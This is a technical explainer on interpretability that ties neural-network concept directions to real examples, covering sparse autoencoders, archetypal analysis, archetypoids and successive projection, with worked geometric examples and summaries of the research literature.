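# Grounding concept directions in real examples with archetypes and prototypes

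## Concept directions and the ways to tie them to examples

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network computes, and in what terms. A network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the input into lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses to compute its own. An image model produces one activation per patch of the picture, and a language model produces one per token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Each activation has 768 numbers in the image model DINOv2 and 2,304 in the language model Gemma-2-2B. An activation can be described as a point in a space with that many dimensions, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

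Single entries of the list are hard to interpret, because one entry often rises for several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is roughly a sum of fixed vectors, one per concept, each multiplied by how strongly the input shows that concept. Each of these vectors is a concept direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" as an example of such a concept. The paper surveys work on superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Only d directions can be at right angles to one another in d dimensions, so in superposition some concept directions overlap, and a measurement along one direction also picks up a little of the concepts whose directions overlap with it.

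Concept directions have to be found in a network's activations. One way is to name a concept, collect inputs that show it and inputs that do not, and fit a linear classifier to the activations from the two sets. This takes a lot of human labour and finds only concepts that someone thought to look for. In concept extraction, an algorithm instead first proposes directions from unlabelled activations, and people then interpret them.

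### Concept extraction as factorization

Run n inputs through the network and stack their activations as the rows of a matrix A, with n rows and d columns. Concept extraction approximates A by a product of two matrices, A ≈ ZD. The dictionary D has k rows, and each row is an atom, a learned concept vector in the same d-dimensional space as the activations. The codes Z have one row per activation and give the amount of each atom that goes into it. For a single activation a with code (z₁, …, zₖ) this reads

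a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ

and the fit minimises the squared error ‖A − ZD‖² over all activations at once.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin et al., 2023) showed that the main extraction methods, though developed separately, all solve this problem under different constraints. The constraints largely determine which dictionary a method finds, because different dictionaries can give the same error. For any invertible k-by-k matrix M, replacing D with MD and Z with ZM⁻¹ leaves the product ZD, and therefore the error, unchanged, but the atoms may point in different directions.

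| Method | Constraint on the codes | Constraint on the atoms | What an atom is |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | a single 1 in each row, zeros elsewhere | none | the centre of a cluster of activations |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | none | unit length, at right angles to one another | a direction of high variance |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | no negative entries | no negative entries | a part that adds to other parts |
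| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | output of a small network, few non-zero entries | none on where they point | a direction that recurs in sums of a few atoms |

Each constraint involves a trade-off. k-means rebuilds every activation as its nearest cluster centre, so it stays close to the data but cannot represent a picture that contains two concepts. PCA achieves the lowest possible error for a given number of atoms, but it can miss a concept that every input shares, such as a dog's head when all the pictures are of dogs, because a feature that never varies adds no variance. It can also rebuild activations with negative entries at a layer that only outputs positive ones. NMF is a compromise between the two. Fel and colleagues compared the three methods on the penultimate layer of the image classifier ResNet50, using ten classes of the ImageNet photo collection, and measured relative errors of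 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. But PCA's rebuilt activations were the farthest from the nearest real ones, at 0.36 against 0.29 for both other methods, so even in this simple setting low error does not guarantee nearness to real activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

SAEs are now the most common of these methods on large networks, mainly because they train in batches by gradient descent, like any other neural network, and so cope with hundreds of millions of activations. An encoder turns an activation x into a code, z = f(Wx + b), where f sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. A decoder multiplies the code by the dictionary and adds a constant offset to give the rebuilt activation x̂. In the basic version, training minimises

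‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the code's entries and λ sets how much reconstruction error to accept in exchange for sparser codes. Many later versions drop the penalty and simply keep the K largest entries.

The dictionary is usually overcomplete, meaning that it has more atoms than the activation has dimensions. Sizes vary widely. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 512 to 2,048 atoms, with 8 to 32 active at a time, while a dictionary for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million. With more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many codes can rebuild the same activation, and requiring the code to be sparse narrows the choice. Sparsity also pushes each atom to specialise in one recurring pattern, which is why researchers hope that atoms will match concepts. However, the loss contains only the rebuilt activation and the code, with no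 term for where an atom lies in relation to the data.

### Hulls and atoms outside them

Two sets from convex geometry, the convex hull and its extreme points, describe where an atom can lie. The convex hull of a set of points contains all their weighted averages, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. For four activations at (1, 1), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), the hull is the triangle with corners at the first three, including its interior. The fourth activation lies inside the triangle and equals half of (1, 1) plus a quarter each of (3, 1) and (1, 3). The corners are the extreme points, which lie between no two other points of the hull and so can't be produced by averaging the other activations. Every other point in the hull is a weighted average of the corners.

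If the weights can sum to anything, the triangle grows into the conic hull, an endless wedge with its tip at the origin and its edges running through (3, 1) and (1, 3). The point (6, 2), twice (3, 1), is in the wedge but not in the triangle. The corner (1, 1) is inside the wedge because it equals a quarter of (3, 1) plus a quarter of (1, 3). The point (3, 0) is outside both.

The convex hull and the conic hull both matter because atoms and reconstructed activations can have different constraints. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposed SAEs whose atoms must stay inside the convex hull of the activations. The codes are non-negative but can be of any size, so the reconstructed activations ZD range over the conic hull.

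Neither limit applies to an ordinary dictionary. For example, the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), with non-negative codes, reconstruct all four activations exactly and satisfy every constraint of NMF. Yet no activation points along either axis; the nearest is about 18 degrees away. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness: NMF's factors span a cone that can open wider than the data require, and the factors then move away from the data and become harder to interpret. An SAE is even less constrained, because its atoms can have entries of either sign.

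A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the true directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, a few frequent and most rare, and fitted four kinds of SAE to them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%.

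Free atoms are partly a practical concern, because researchers find out what an atom does by pushing an activation along it and watching the output. Fel and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that if the atom's direction is unrelated to the data, the push may not trigger any meaningful mechanism in the network. The later layers were trained on activations from real inputs, so they are not guaranteed to behave sensibly on others. For such an atom, the researcher also has no input to show as an example of the concept. The atom could still be correct, because if two concepts always occur together, their true directions may well lie outside the observed data, as the axes do in the plane.

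### Four degrees of tie

The strictest way to ground an atom is to set it equal to the activation of one real input, which the researcher can then inspect. This means D = CA, where each row of C has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. K-medoids clustering does this, as does archetypoid analysis, which picks real data points to serve as pure types. Some neural classifiers apply the same idea by storing prototypes that match training images or parts of them. An atom chosen this way includes everything the activation encodes about its example, even what is unrelated to the concept, and fitting the atoms becomes a discrete search over data points.

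If each row of C holds non-negative weights that sum to one, each atom is a weighted average of examples and lies in their convex hull. Archetypal analysis, which Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced in 1994, works this way, as does the strict form of the hull-constrained SAE. k-means also ties its cluster centres to examples, since each centre is the plain average of the cluster's members. Each atom now corresponds to a list of inputs and weights instead of a single input. The list is easy to read when three inputs carry most of the weight, but close to useless when ten thousand share it.

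A relaxed tie lets the atom lie near such an average instead of on it. The usual reason for relaxing the tie is that the pure form of a concept may fall just outside the data. In the relaxed version of the hull-constrained SAE, D = CA + Λ, where no row of Λ is longer than a small distance δ (in practice a reduced set of candidate points stands in for A). Archetypal analysis has an older relaxation, also with a parameter δ, which lets the weights sum to anything between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. Changing the sum of the weights only rescales a point of the hull, so the atom stays in the conic hull, whereas Λ can move it in any direction. The relaxed tie weakens as the distance δ grows relative to the spread of the activations, and a large enough δ removes it.

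The loosest way to tie atoms to examples is to learn the atoms without constraining them to match examples, then find examples afterwards. Researchers fit the dictionary, gather the inputs with the largest code for each atom, and label the atom by what those inputs have in common, often using a language model to write the label. This is common practice with SAEs. It doesn't guarantee that an atom lies close to its examples, because an input can have the largest code for an atom while its activation points mostly in other directions.

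Labels of this kind are weak evidence that the direction means anything. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT, in which annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences that scored highest along a direction. The annotators found one in 80% of the sets for BERT's own coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% for sentences drawn at random. The highest-scoring sentences along almost any direction resemble one another because nearby points in the space tend to have similar content. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar result with SAEs on real language-model activations. When they froze parts of the SAE at random values, or kept the atoms close to their random starting points, the SAEs still scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

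### Closeness to data and faithfulness to the model

All four ties concern how an atom relates to the activations, not what the network does with them. Closeness to data is how near an atom lies to activations that real inputs produced. Faithfulness to the model is whether an explanation correctly describes what the network uses. Alcacer and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean closeness when they list "faithfulness to observed data" among the merits of archetypal analysis, since they are referring to the fact that archetypes stay inside the hull.

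A dictionary that reconstructs activations closely may not be faithful to what the network uses. Fel and colleagues illustrated this in 2023 with photographs of St Bernards. Grass may account for a good part of the activations, so a dictionary needs an atom for grass to reconstruct them well, but the classifier may not need the grass to recognise the dog. Training for reconstruction rewards capturing any variation in the activations, whether or not the network uses it. Shi and colleagues report a case from work by Dan Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE had 593 atoms clustered around one high-variance direction. Replacing the values along that direction with values from other inputs, at every token after the first, barely changed the network's output. An SAE trained to preserve both the output and the later activations had two atoms for the same direction.

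Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted SAEs to the Pythia language models and to copies with randomized parameters. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels for the SAE atoms scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained models. However, the atoms from random networks fired mostly on one or a few specific tokens, and did not grow more abstract in later layers as the trained ones did. A hull constraint would not solve this problem, because an average of a random network's activations also lies in their convex hull but reflects nothing that the network learned.

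Conversely, patching along a direction can change the output as though the direction carried a concept, by a route that the difference between the inputs does not normally take. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), which Fel and colleagues cite for the danger of free atoms, shows how this happens. Activation patching takes the network's activation on an input B and replaces its component along a unit vector v with the component from another input A. If these components are p_B and p_A, the patch adds (p_A − p_B)v. Suppose u and w are perpendicular unit vectors. Along u, the disconnected direction, the activations for A and B differ by g, but later layers ignore u. Along w, the dormant direction, A and B agree, but a change would affect the output. If v = (u + w)/√2, the components along v differ by g/√2, so the patch adds (g/2)u + (g/2)w. Later layers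 ignore the part along u, but the part along w changes the output, even though A and B do not differ along w.

Makelov and colleagues found this in a real language model, on the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. In a layer that contributes almost nothing to the task, they used gradient descent to find a direction that seemed to carry the position of the names. Real activations vary along their disconnected direction, so checking whether it lies near the data would not expose it. Their dormant direction hardly varies between the two inputs but can still drive the output. An atom that points away from the data may therefore mislead a researcher who probes it, by producing a clear and convincing effect that plays no part in the network's ordinary computation.

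## Fitting archetypes to a set of activations

Archetypal analysis, which makes every atom an average of data points, comes from statistics. Cutler and Breiman (1994), in *Archetypal Analysis*, traced it to a problem in air-pollution research. A computer model of ozone chemistry took about 24 hours to simulate 24 hours, so researchers could simulate only a few days per project and had to choose which ones. Cutler and Breiman looked for a few extreme days that could be mixed to approximate every other day. In 330 days of measurements from Los Angeles, one of three such archetypes had ozone at the 92nd percentile, high temperature and poor visibility, which is a typical hot summer day there. PCA had been hard to interpret on this kind of data. On six head measurements from 200 Swiss soldiers, some of its patterns had a negative distance between two points on the head.

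For a network, the data points are N activations with d entries each, the rows of a matrix X. (The literature on archetypal analysis writes X for the data and S for the codes, where the previous section had A and Z.) The method minimises

‖X − SCX‖²

where C has K rows and N columns, S has N rows and K columns, and both have non-negative entries and rows that sum to one. The K archetypes are the rows of CX, and each rebuilt activation is in turn a weighted average of them.

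Each code must sum to one, unlike in the hull-constrained SAE, so a rebuilt activation always lies in the polytope (solid figure) whose corners are the archetypes. The error is the sum of squared distances from the activations to this polytope, and fitting means placing the K archetypes inside the cloud of activations to make that sum as small as possible.

The condition on S also makes archetypes locations rather than directions. Adding the same vector to every activation shifts every archetype by that vector and leaves S and C unchanged, so an archetype's direction from the origin has no meaning by itself. A concept direction has to be computed as a difference between two points, such as an archetype minus the mean activation.

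### The alternating algorithm

The problem is not convex when both S and C are unknown, so an algorithm can stop at a solution that is only locally the best. With either matrix fixed, finding the other is a convex least-squares problem. Cutler and Breiman therefore alternate between the two:

1. Choose K starting archetypes.
2. Hold the archetypes fixed and find, for each activation, the nearest point of the polytope. The weights that produce this point become the activation's row of S.
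3. Hold S fixed and update the archetypes one at a time. For each, compute the position that would minimise the error if it could lie anywhere, then move it to the nearest point in the convex hull of the data. The weights that produce this point become the archetype's row of C.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass barely lowers the error.

The free position in step 3 has a closed form. If zⱼ is the j-th archetype and sᵢⱼ its weight in activation i, the free position of archetype k is

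v = Σᵢ sᵢₖ (xᵢ − Σⱼ≠ₖ sᵢⱼzⱼ) / Σᵢ sᵢₖ²

The bracket is the part of activation i that the other archetypes leave unexplained. Activations that rely heavily on archetype k count for most.

Cutler and Breiman make the weights sum to one by appending the same large number to the target vector and to every vector in the mixture. Weights with any other sum then produce a large mismatch in that entry. No step of the algorithm can raise the error, but the solution it converges to depends on the starting point.

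### Where the archetypes lie

Cutler and Breiman proved three facts about the best solutions. With K = 1, the mean activation minimises the error. When K equals the number of data points on the boundary of the hull, using those points as archetypes gives zero error, because every data point lies within their hull. For values of K between these two, at least one best set of archetypes lies entirely on the boundary.

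To prove the last fact, suppose one archetype lies strictly inside the hull. We can move it directly away from any other archetype until it reaches the boundary. Its old position then lies between two archetypes, so the new polytope contains the old one, and no activation is farther from the new polytope than it was from the old one.

The theorem guarantees that at least one best set lies on the boundary, but others may not. The literature sometimes blurs this distinction. For example, Bauckhage (2014) writes in *A Note on Archetypal Analysis and the Approximation of Convex Hulls* that archetypes necessarily lie on the hull. *Consistency of archetypal analysis* (Osting, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample in the plane, where one of the optimal triangles has a corner inside the hull. Moving that corner outward enlarges the triangle but brings it no closer to any data point. If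 K exceeds the number of corners of the hull, the extra archetypes can lie anywhere inside it.

This last case rarely arises with activations. Mørup and Hansen (2010), in *Archetypal Analysis for Machine Learning*, note that the expected number of corners grows exponentially with the dimension. In a space of several hundred dimensions, nearly every activation may be a corner, so zero error would require about as many archetypes as activations. A usable fit has far fewer archetypes than corners, so it only approximates the hull.

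### A worked example

The best single archetype for the five points (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4), (1, 1) and (3, 3) is their mean, (1.6, 1.6), which gives an error of 26.4. Four archetypes bring the error to zero, because four of the points are the corners of the convex hull and the fifth, (1, 1), lies inside it.

With K = 3, the best choice among the real points is (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their triangle contains (1, 1) but not (3, 3). The nearest point in the triangle to (3, 3) is (2, 2), at a squared distance of 2, so the total error is 2.00.

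When the algorithm runs from there, the archetype at (0, 0) stays in place because the only points that use it are already rebuilt exactly. The archetype at (4, 0) supplies half of the code for (3, 3), and its free position is about (4.38, 0.38), which is outside the hull. The nearest point of the hull is about 8% of the way along the edge from (4, 0) to (3, 3). Moving the archetype there lowers the error to 1.92.

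Further passes bring the second and third archetypes to matching positions on their edges towards (3, 3). When both have gone a fraction t of the way, they stand at (4 − t, 3t) and (3t, 4 − t). The point (3, 3) then contributes 2(1 − t)² to the error. The corners (4, 0) and (0, 4) now stick out of the triangle, and each contributes 10t². The total,

2(1 − t)² + 20t²

is smallest at t = 1/11, where it equals 220/121, or about 1.82. Each of the two archetypes is now ten parts one real point and one part (3, 3).

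The better archetypes are therefore mixtures, and restricting archetypes to real points, as archetypoid analysis does, raises the error by 10% here. Bauckhage made the same comparison for an idealised case in which all corners of the hull are equally far apart. With q corners, K mixtures reach an error of q − K, while the best K real corners leave an error of (q − K)(K + 1)/K. The error with real points is thus a third higher at K = 3 but only 5% higher at K = 20. Real data don't have such regular hulls, so these figures are only a guide to how the difference shrinks as K grows.

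### Starting points

Cutler and Breiman drew their starting archetypes at random from the data and warned against choosing points close together, because these can slow the algorithm or lead it to a poor local optimum. Two later procedures spread the starting points out.

FurthestSum, from Mørup and Hansen, starts with a random point and repeatedly adds the data point with the largest sum of distances to those already chosen. It then discards the random first point and picks a replacement by the same rule. Every point it adds lies on the hull, because the sum of distances from an average of several points can't exceed the largest such sum from those points. If the random start in the worked example is (1, 1), the procedure adds (4, 0) and (0, 4), then replaces (1, 1) with (0, 0), which gives the best three real points.

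AA++, which Alcacer and colleagues describe in their survey, picks each new point at random, with probability proportional to its squared distance from the convex hull of the points chosen so far. After (4, 0) and (0, 4), the squared distances are 8 for (0, 0) and 2 each for (1, 1) and (3, 3), so it picks (0, 0) with probability 2/3. It never picks a point that the chosen ones can already rebuild exactly. Neither procedure guarantees the best solution, and the survey also recommends several restarts.

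### Number of archetypes and outliers

There is no generally accepted way to choose K. The usual method is to plot the error as a share of the error at K = 1 and look for the K where the curve flattens. In the example, the error at K = 3 is 7% of the error at K = 1. Another method is to repeat the fit from different starting points and keep the largest K at which the runs still agree. Alcacer and colleagues did this for an aerial image of farmland recorded at 200 wavelengths and found reliable solutions up to K = 6.

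Unlike PCA, which adds components one at a time, archetypal analysis fits all the archetypes together, so adding one can move the others. In the example, going from three to four archetypes moves two of them from their mixed positions back to (4, 0) and (0, 4). A researcher who has interpreted 50 archetypes may therefore have to start again after fitting 51.

Archetypes tend to lie on the boundary of the data, so outliers influence them strongly, and a single stray activation can be enough to determine one. Robust versions replace the squared error with a loss that gives distant points less influence. The Huber loss grows quadratically for small distances but only linearly for large ones, while Tukey's bisquare loss becomes constant beyond some distance. Both reduce the gain from stretching the polytope to reach a stray point. With activations, however, a robust fit can discard rare concepts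 along with meaningless outliers, because the loss may not distinguish between them.

### Cost

Updating the archetypes takes much more computation than updating the codes when the dataset is large. The code update solves N small problems with K unknowns each, while the archetype update solves K problems with N unknowns each. *Probabilistic methods for approximate archetypal analysis* (Han, Osting and colleagues, 2021) identifies the archetype update as the step that becomes infeasible on large data. With a hundred million activations and 1,000 archetypes, C alone would have 10¹¹ entries.

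Alcacer and colleagues compare how the computation per update scales for each solver. In the table, a is the number of data points with non-zero weight in an archetype during the update, usually far below N. The figures leave out the computation of the archetypes and the reconstructed data, which is of order NdK and common to all the solvers.

| Solver | Codes | Archetypes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative least squares (the original) | NK³ | Ka³ |
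| Sequential minimal optimization: shifts weight between two archetypes at a time | NK² | KN² |
| Projected gradient: steps downhill, sets negative weights to zero, rescales each row | NdK | NdK |

The gradient solver needs many more iterations than the other two, but the computation per iteration grows only linearly with N, so it is the usual choice for large data sets. A more drastic way to reduce computation is to mix the archetypes from a small set of candidate points instead of all N. Mørup and Hansen use FurthestSum to pick the candidates. Han and colleagues compress the data to fewer dimensions and use random projections to find points near the hull's corners. They prove that the result is close to the best possible if the data lie near a low-dimensional subspace and a polytope with few corners approximates their hull well. The second condition has to be checked separately for a given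 layer's activations.

### Codes that are not unique

In d dimensions, d + 1 archetypes are enough to write any point of their hull as a weighted average. With more than that, a point can have several codes. If all four corners of the example are archetypes, the point (1, 1) equals half of (0, 0) plus a quarter each of (4, 0) and (0, 4), but also two thirds of (0, 0) plus one third of (3, 3). Both codes are exact, so the choice between them depends on the solver.

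This limits how large an archetypal dictionary can usefully be. For an image model with 768-dimensional activations, an activation can have more than one code once there are more than 769 archetypes, and an overcomplete SAE dictionary normally has far more entries than that. The usual sparsity penalty doesn't help, because it penalises the sum of the weights, which is always one here. Choosing among the codes requires another rule, such as a preference for archetypes near the activation.

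Archetypal analysis removes the ambiguity in which an invertible matrix M turns one dictionary into another with the same error. Mørup and Hansen proved that M can only reorder the archetypes if each archetype draws on at least one data point that no other archetype uses. Alcacer and colleagues state the theorem with a second condition, that for each archetype some activation has a code consisting of that archetype alone. M and its inverse must then both be non-negative, and because M's rows sum to one, M can only be a reordering. The theorem doesn't exclude a different polytope with an equally low error, and it doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds the best one.

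### What more data guarantees

Osting and colleagues proved that archetypal analysis is consistent, meaning that its estimates stabilize as the sample grows. Their proof assumes that the data are independent draws from a distribution with bounded support, so all possible data points lie within some fixed distance of the origin. If the best set of archetypes for the whole distribution is unique, the archetypes fitted to larger and larger samples converge to it. If there are several best sets, only a subsequence of the fits needs to converge. For example, when points are spread evenly over a disk, the corners of any regular K-sided polygon inscribed in the disk are a best set of archetypes.

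The distribution must be bounded because the hull of a sample from an unbounded distribution keeps growing as the sample grows, so the archetypes don't converge. Cutler and Breiman avoided this problem in a simulation by discarding every draw outside the 95% contour of a normal distribution. Osting and colleagues instead add a penalty on the spread of the archetypes around their mean, and prove that this modified method is consistent under a further technical condition on the distribution. The penalty has to be small, because a large one shrinks all the archetypes towards the mean of the data.

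The theorem is of limited use for activations. Layers that normalise the length of their output have bounded activations, but tokens from one text, or patches from one picture, are not independent draws. The guaranteed convergence is also very slow in high dimensions. For a distribution that fills a convex region, the bound on the excess error is proportional to (log N / N)^(1/d), where N is the number of points and d is the number of dimensions. With a hundred million points, this expression is about 0.0004 in two dimensions and about 0.98 in 768. Actual fits may improve much faster, for example if the activations lie close to a space of far fewer dimensions, but the bound doesn't guarantee this.

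### Kernel and neural versions

Averages of activations make poor archetypes if the data lie along a curved surface, because the average of two points on the surface may be far from it. A researcher can address this by transforming the data first. The objective depends on X only through the inner products between data points, so these can be replaced with a kernel, a function that gives the inner product of two points after a non-linear transformation. The archetypes are then averages of transformed points. In general no input corresponds to such an average, so the researcher can only list the examples in it and their weights. Storing the inner products also takes memory proportional to N².

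Neural versions learn the transformation. *Finding Archetypal Spaces Using Neural Networks* (van Dijk, Tong and colleagues, 2019) introduced AAnet, which trains an autoencoder whose middle layer describes each input as a mixture of archetypes. *Deep Archetypal Analysis* (Keller, Samarin and colleagues, 2019) uses a variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a probability distribution, and fixes the K archetypes in advance at the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to K − 1 dimensions. That can be too few dimensions for complicated images, so *Revisiting Deep Archetypal Analysis for Phenotype Discovery in High Content Imaging* (Wieser, Siegismund and Steigele, 2025) replaces the simplex with a sphere.

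Learning the transformation ties the archetypes less closely to the data. In the worked example, (1, 1) is an average of other points, so no choice of K can make it a corner of the hull. But a flexible encoder can bend the plane so that (1, 1) lands outside the hull of the other four points, and the decoder can learn to reverse the bend without increasing reconstruction error. Almost any point can become an archetype this way. AAnet adds noise to its middle layer to discourage such solutions, but the noise isn't guaranteed to prevent them.

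*Learning Extremal Representations with Deep Archetypal Analysis* (Keller, Samarin and colleagues, 2020) argues that the model needs side information (extra knowledge about each input) to determine what counts as extreme. Alcacer and colleagues report that, in this work, the same molecules gave archetypes of clearly different composition and structure when the side information changed. This is a good reason to fit archetypes directly to the activations when studying an existing network, because archetypes in a newly learned space may reflect the added encoder more than the network.

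### Archetypes of network features

In *Unsupervised Learning of Artistic Styles with Archetypal Style Analysis*, Wynen, Schmid and Mairal (2018) fitted archetypes to the features of a fixed network. They ran paintings through the image classifier VGG-19 and described each painting's style by the means and covariances of the activations at five layers. After reducing these descriptions to 4,096 dimensions, they computed 256 archetypes from 95,997 artworks and 32 from 1,154 works by van Gogh.

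The hull constraint makes each archetype an average of covariance matrices, which is itself a valid covariance matrix. Each archetype therefore defines a style that an image generator can apply to a picture, whereas an unconstrained atom might not. The paintings with the largest weights in an archetype usually shared a type of brushstroke or a range of colours, but those with smaller weights were often hard to interpret. One archetype consisted only of portraits, so the supposed style included subject matter. Some paintings had codes spread over so many archetypes that the codes didn't clearly describe their style.

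Wedenborg, Dorszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Latent Representations of Neural Networks with Archetypal Analysis*, fitted separate archetypes at each layer of trained convolutional networks and vision transformers. This shows how the extremes change from layer to layer, and it describes the network's representation of an input at each layer as a mixture of that layer's archetypes. They report that the archetypes are robust. Because the archetypes are fitted after training and don't change the network, the mixture describes the activation but doesn't show that later layers use its components.

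In *The Polytopal Neural Network*, Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues (2026) build the constraint into the network. After chosen layers, the network replaces each activation with a point in a learned polytope and passes only that point to the next layer. The mixture weights in the explanation are therefore the ones the network computes with. The constraint lowered accuracy slightly. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a model with 128 archetypes reached 78.6%, compared with 81.2% without the constraint. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, a model with 25 archetypes reached 89.1%, compared with 90.4%.

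The archetypes here are less closely tied to real examples than in the 1994 method. To save memory, the smaller classifiers learn a limited set of blended inputs, each a weighted average of training images, and build the archetypes from the activations of these blends. A blended image's activation may lie outside the hull of the real images' activations.

Where the later layers are non-linear, the weights also don't show how much each archetype matters to the output. Wedenborg and colleagues tested this by removing the archetype with the largest weight and rescaling the rest. In the convolutional classifier, removing that archetype changed more predictions than removing one at random.

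## Selecting real examples as the atoms

If every atom must be the activation of one real input, fitting the dictionary means choosing K of the N activations. Two standard methods do this, and they differ only in the codes they allow. k-medoids clustering gives each row of S a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so it rebuilds every activation as the nearest chosen example. Archetypoid analysis, introduced in *Archetypoids* (Vinué, Epifanio and Alemany, 2015), allows any non-negative weights that sum to one, so it rebuilds each activation as a weighted average of chosen examples.

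This difference in the codes changes which examples are worth choosing. In k-medoids, every activation should have a chosen example close to it, so the method favours typical cases. With K = 1 it picks the medoid, the data point with the smallest average distance to all the others. Archetypoids can also represent activations that lie between them, so they usually work best when spread out. For the five points of the previous section, (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4), (1, 1) and (3, 3), both methods choose (4, 0) and (0, 4) when K = 3. As its third example k-medoids takes (1, 1), which is reasonably close to both remaining points, whereas archetypoid analysis takes the corner (0, 0).

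However, archetypoids are not always corners of the hull. *Functional archetype and archetypoid analysis* (Epifanio, 2016) gives a counterexample that amounts to four points in the plane: (0, 0), (1, 0.8), (0.8, 1) and (0.9, 0.9). The last point is not a corner, because it lies halfway between the second and third. With K = 2, the best choice is (0, 0) and (0.9, 0.9), with an error of 0.04. Replacing (0.9, 0.9) with (1, 0.8) or (0.8, 1) raises the error to about 0.10. When there are fewer atoms than corners, a point in the middle of a cluster of corners can represent the cluster better than any one of them.

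Epifanio also applied the method to 35 Canadian weather stations, using their mean monthly temperatures. The four archetypoids were Montreal, Resolute, Dawson and Victoria, one from each of Canada's four climate zones. *Subarchetypal Analysis* (2026) still lists choosing K at the point where the error curve flattens as the most common method.

### The build-and-swap search

An algorithm can't move an atom gradually from one data point to another, so Vinué and colleagues adapted a search procedure from k-medoids:

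1. Build: choose K starting examples.
2. Swap: exchange one chosen example for one unchosen data point, recompute the codes of all the data, and record the error. Do this for every possible pair.
3. Keep the exchange that gives the lowest error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no exchange lowers the error.

There are four ways to choose the starting examples. Three of them first fit ordinary mixed archetypes, then take for each archetype the nearest real point, the point whose code gives that archetype the most weight, or the point that contributes most to the archetype. The fourth, FurthestSum, picks points far from one another.

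The swaps matter because replacing a mixed archetype with a nearby real case can greatly increase the error. Vinué and colleagues fitted three atoms to six body measurements of US Air Force personnel, for use in cockpit design. Replacing each mixed archetype with the nearest real person raised the error by 47%. After swaps from four different starting points, the error was only 0.03% to 4% above that of the mixed archetypes. But each starting point led to a different set of people, so at least three of the four searches had stopped at local optima.

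An exhaustive search would find the best set, but it is rarely feasible. Choosing three archetypoids from the body scans of 470 women meant trying about 17 million sets, which took 20 days on one computer. The swap search found the same three women in a few minutes. Each round tries K(N − K) exchanges, or 1,401 here. With a million activations and 1,000 atoms, a round would try about a billion exchanges, and each would require new codes for a million activations. The search is therefore practical on a network only for a small sample of activations or few atoms.

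### Greedy selection of extreme points

Greedy methods choose one example at a time and never reconsider it. The best known is the successive projection algorithm, which Barbarino and Gillis (2024) analyse in *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm*. One version of it works as follows:

1. Pick the longest activation and subtract it from all the activations, so that it moves to the origin.
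2. Pick the longest of the resulting vectors, p.
3. Remove from every vector r its component along p, replacing r with r − (r·p / ‖p‖²)p.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K examples.

In the five-point example, (3, 3) is the longest vector. Subtracting it from every point turns (0, 0) into (−3, −3), with a squared length of 18. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) become (1, −3) and (−3, 1), with squared lengths of 10, and (1, 1) becomes (−2, −2), with a squared length of 8. The algorithm therefore picks (0, 0) next. The component of (1, −3) along p = (−3, −3) is p/3, and removing it leaves (2, −2). The same step leaves (−2, 2) for (0, 4) and the zero vector for (1, 1). The two nonzero vectors are equally long, so suppose the algorithm picks (4, 0).

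The length of a new point's remainder is its height above the figure that the earlier points span. Picking the point with the largest remainder therefore adds the most volume to that figure. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) notes that greedily maximizing the volume of a simplex is the same algorithm as successive projection. *Yes we can* (2010) presented a volume-maximizing method for very large matrices, and the method's running time grows only linearly.

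Greedy selection can do much worse than the best choice. The greedy set of (3, 3), (0, 0) and (4, 0) leaves (0, 4) at a squared distance of 8 from the triangle, while the best three real points have an error of 2. A single round of swaps corrects this by replacing (3, 3) with (0, 4). Vinué and colleagues found a similar gap on 50 points drawn from a normal distribution. With four atoms, simplex volume maximization had an error of 0.030, compared with 0.008 for archetypoids.

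Successive projection is fast because each pick requires roughly one multiplication of the data matrix by a vector, so the total computation grows in proportion to NdK. Suppose every activation is a mixture of r true corners plus noise of length at most ε, and each corner appears almost pure somewhere in the data (a later section examines this second condition). If the noise is small enough, successive projection is guaranteed to select a point within a constant times κ²ε of each true corner. Here κ is the length of the longest corner divided by the smallest singular value of the matrix of corners, and it grows as the corners come closer to being linearly dependent. Barbarino and Gillis proved that this bound can't be improved in general when there are three or more corners.

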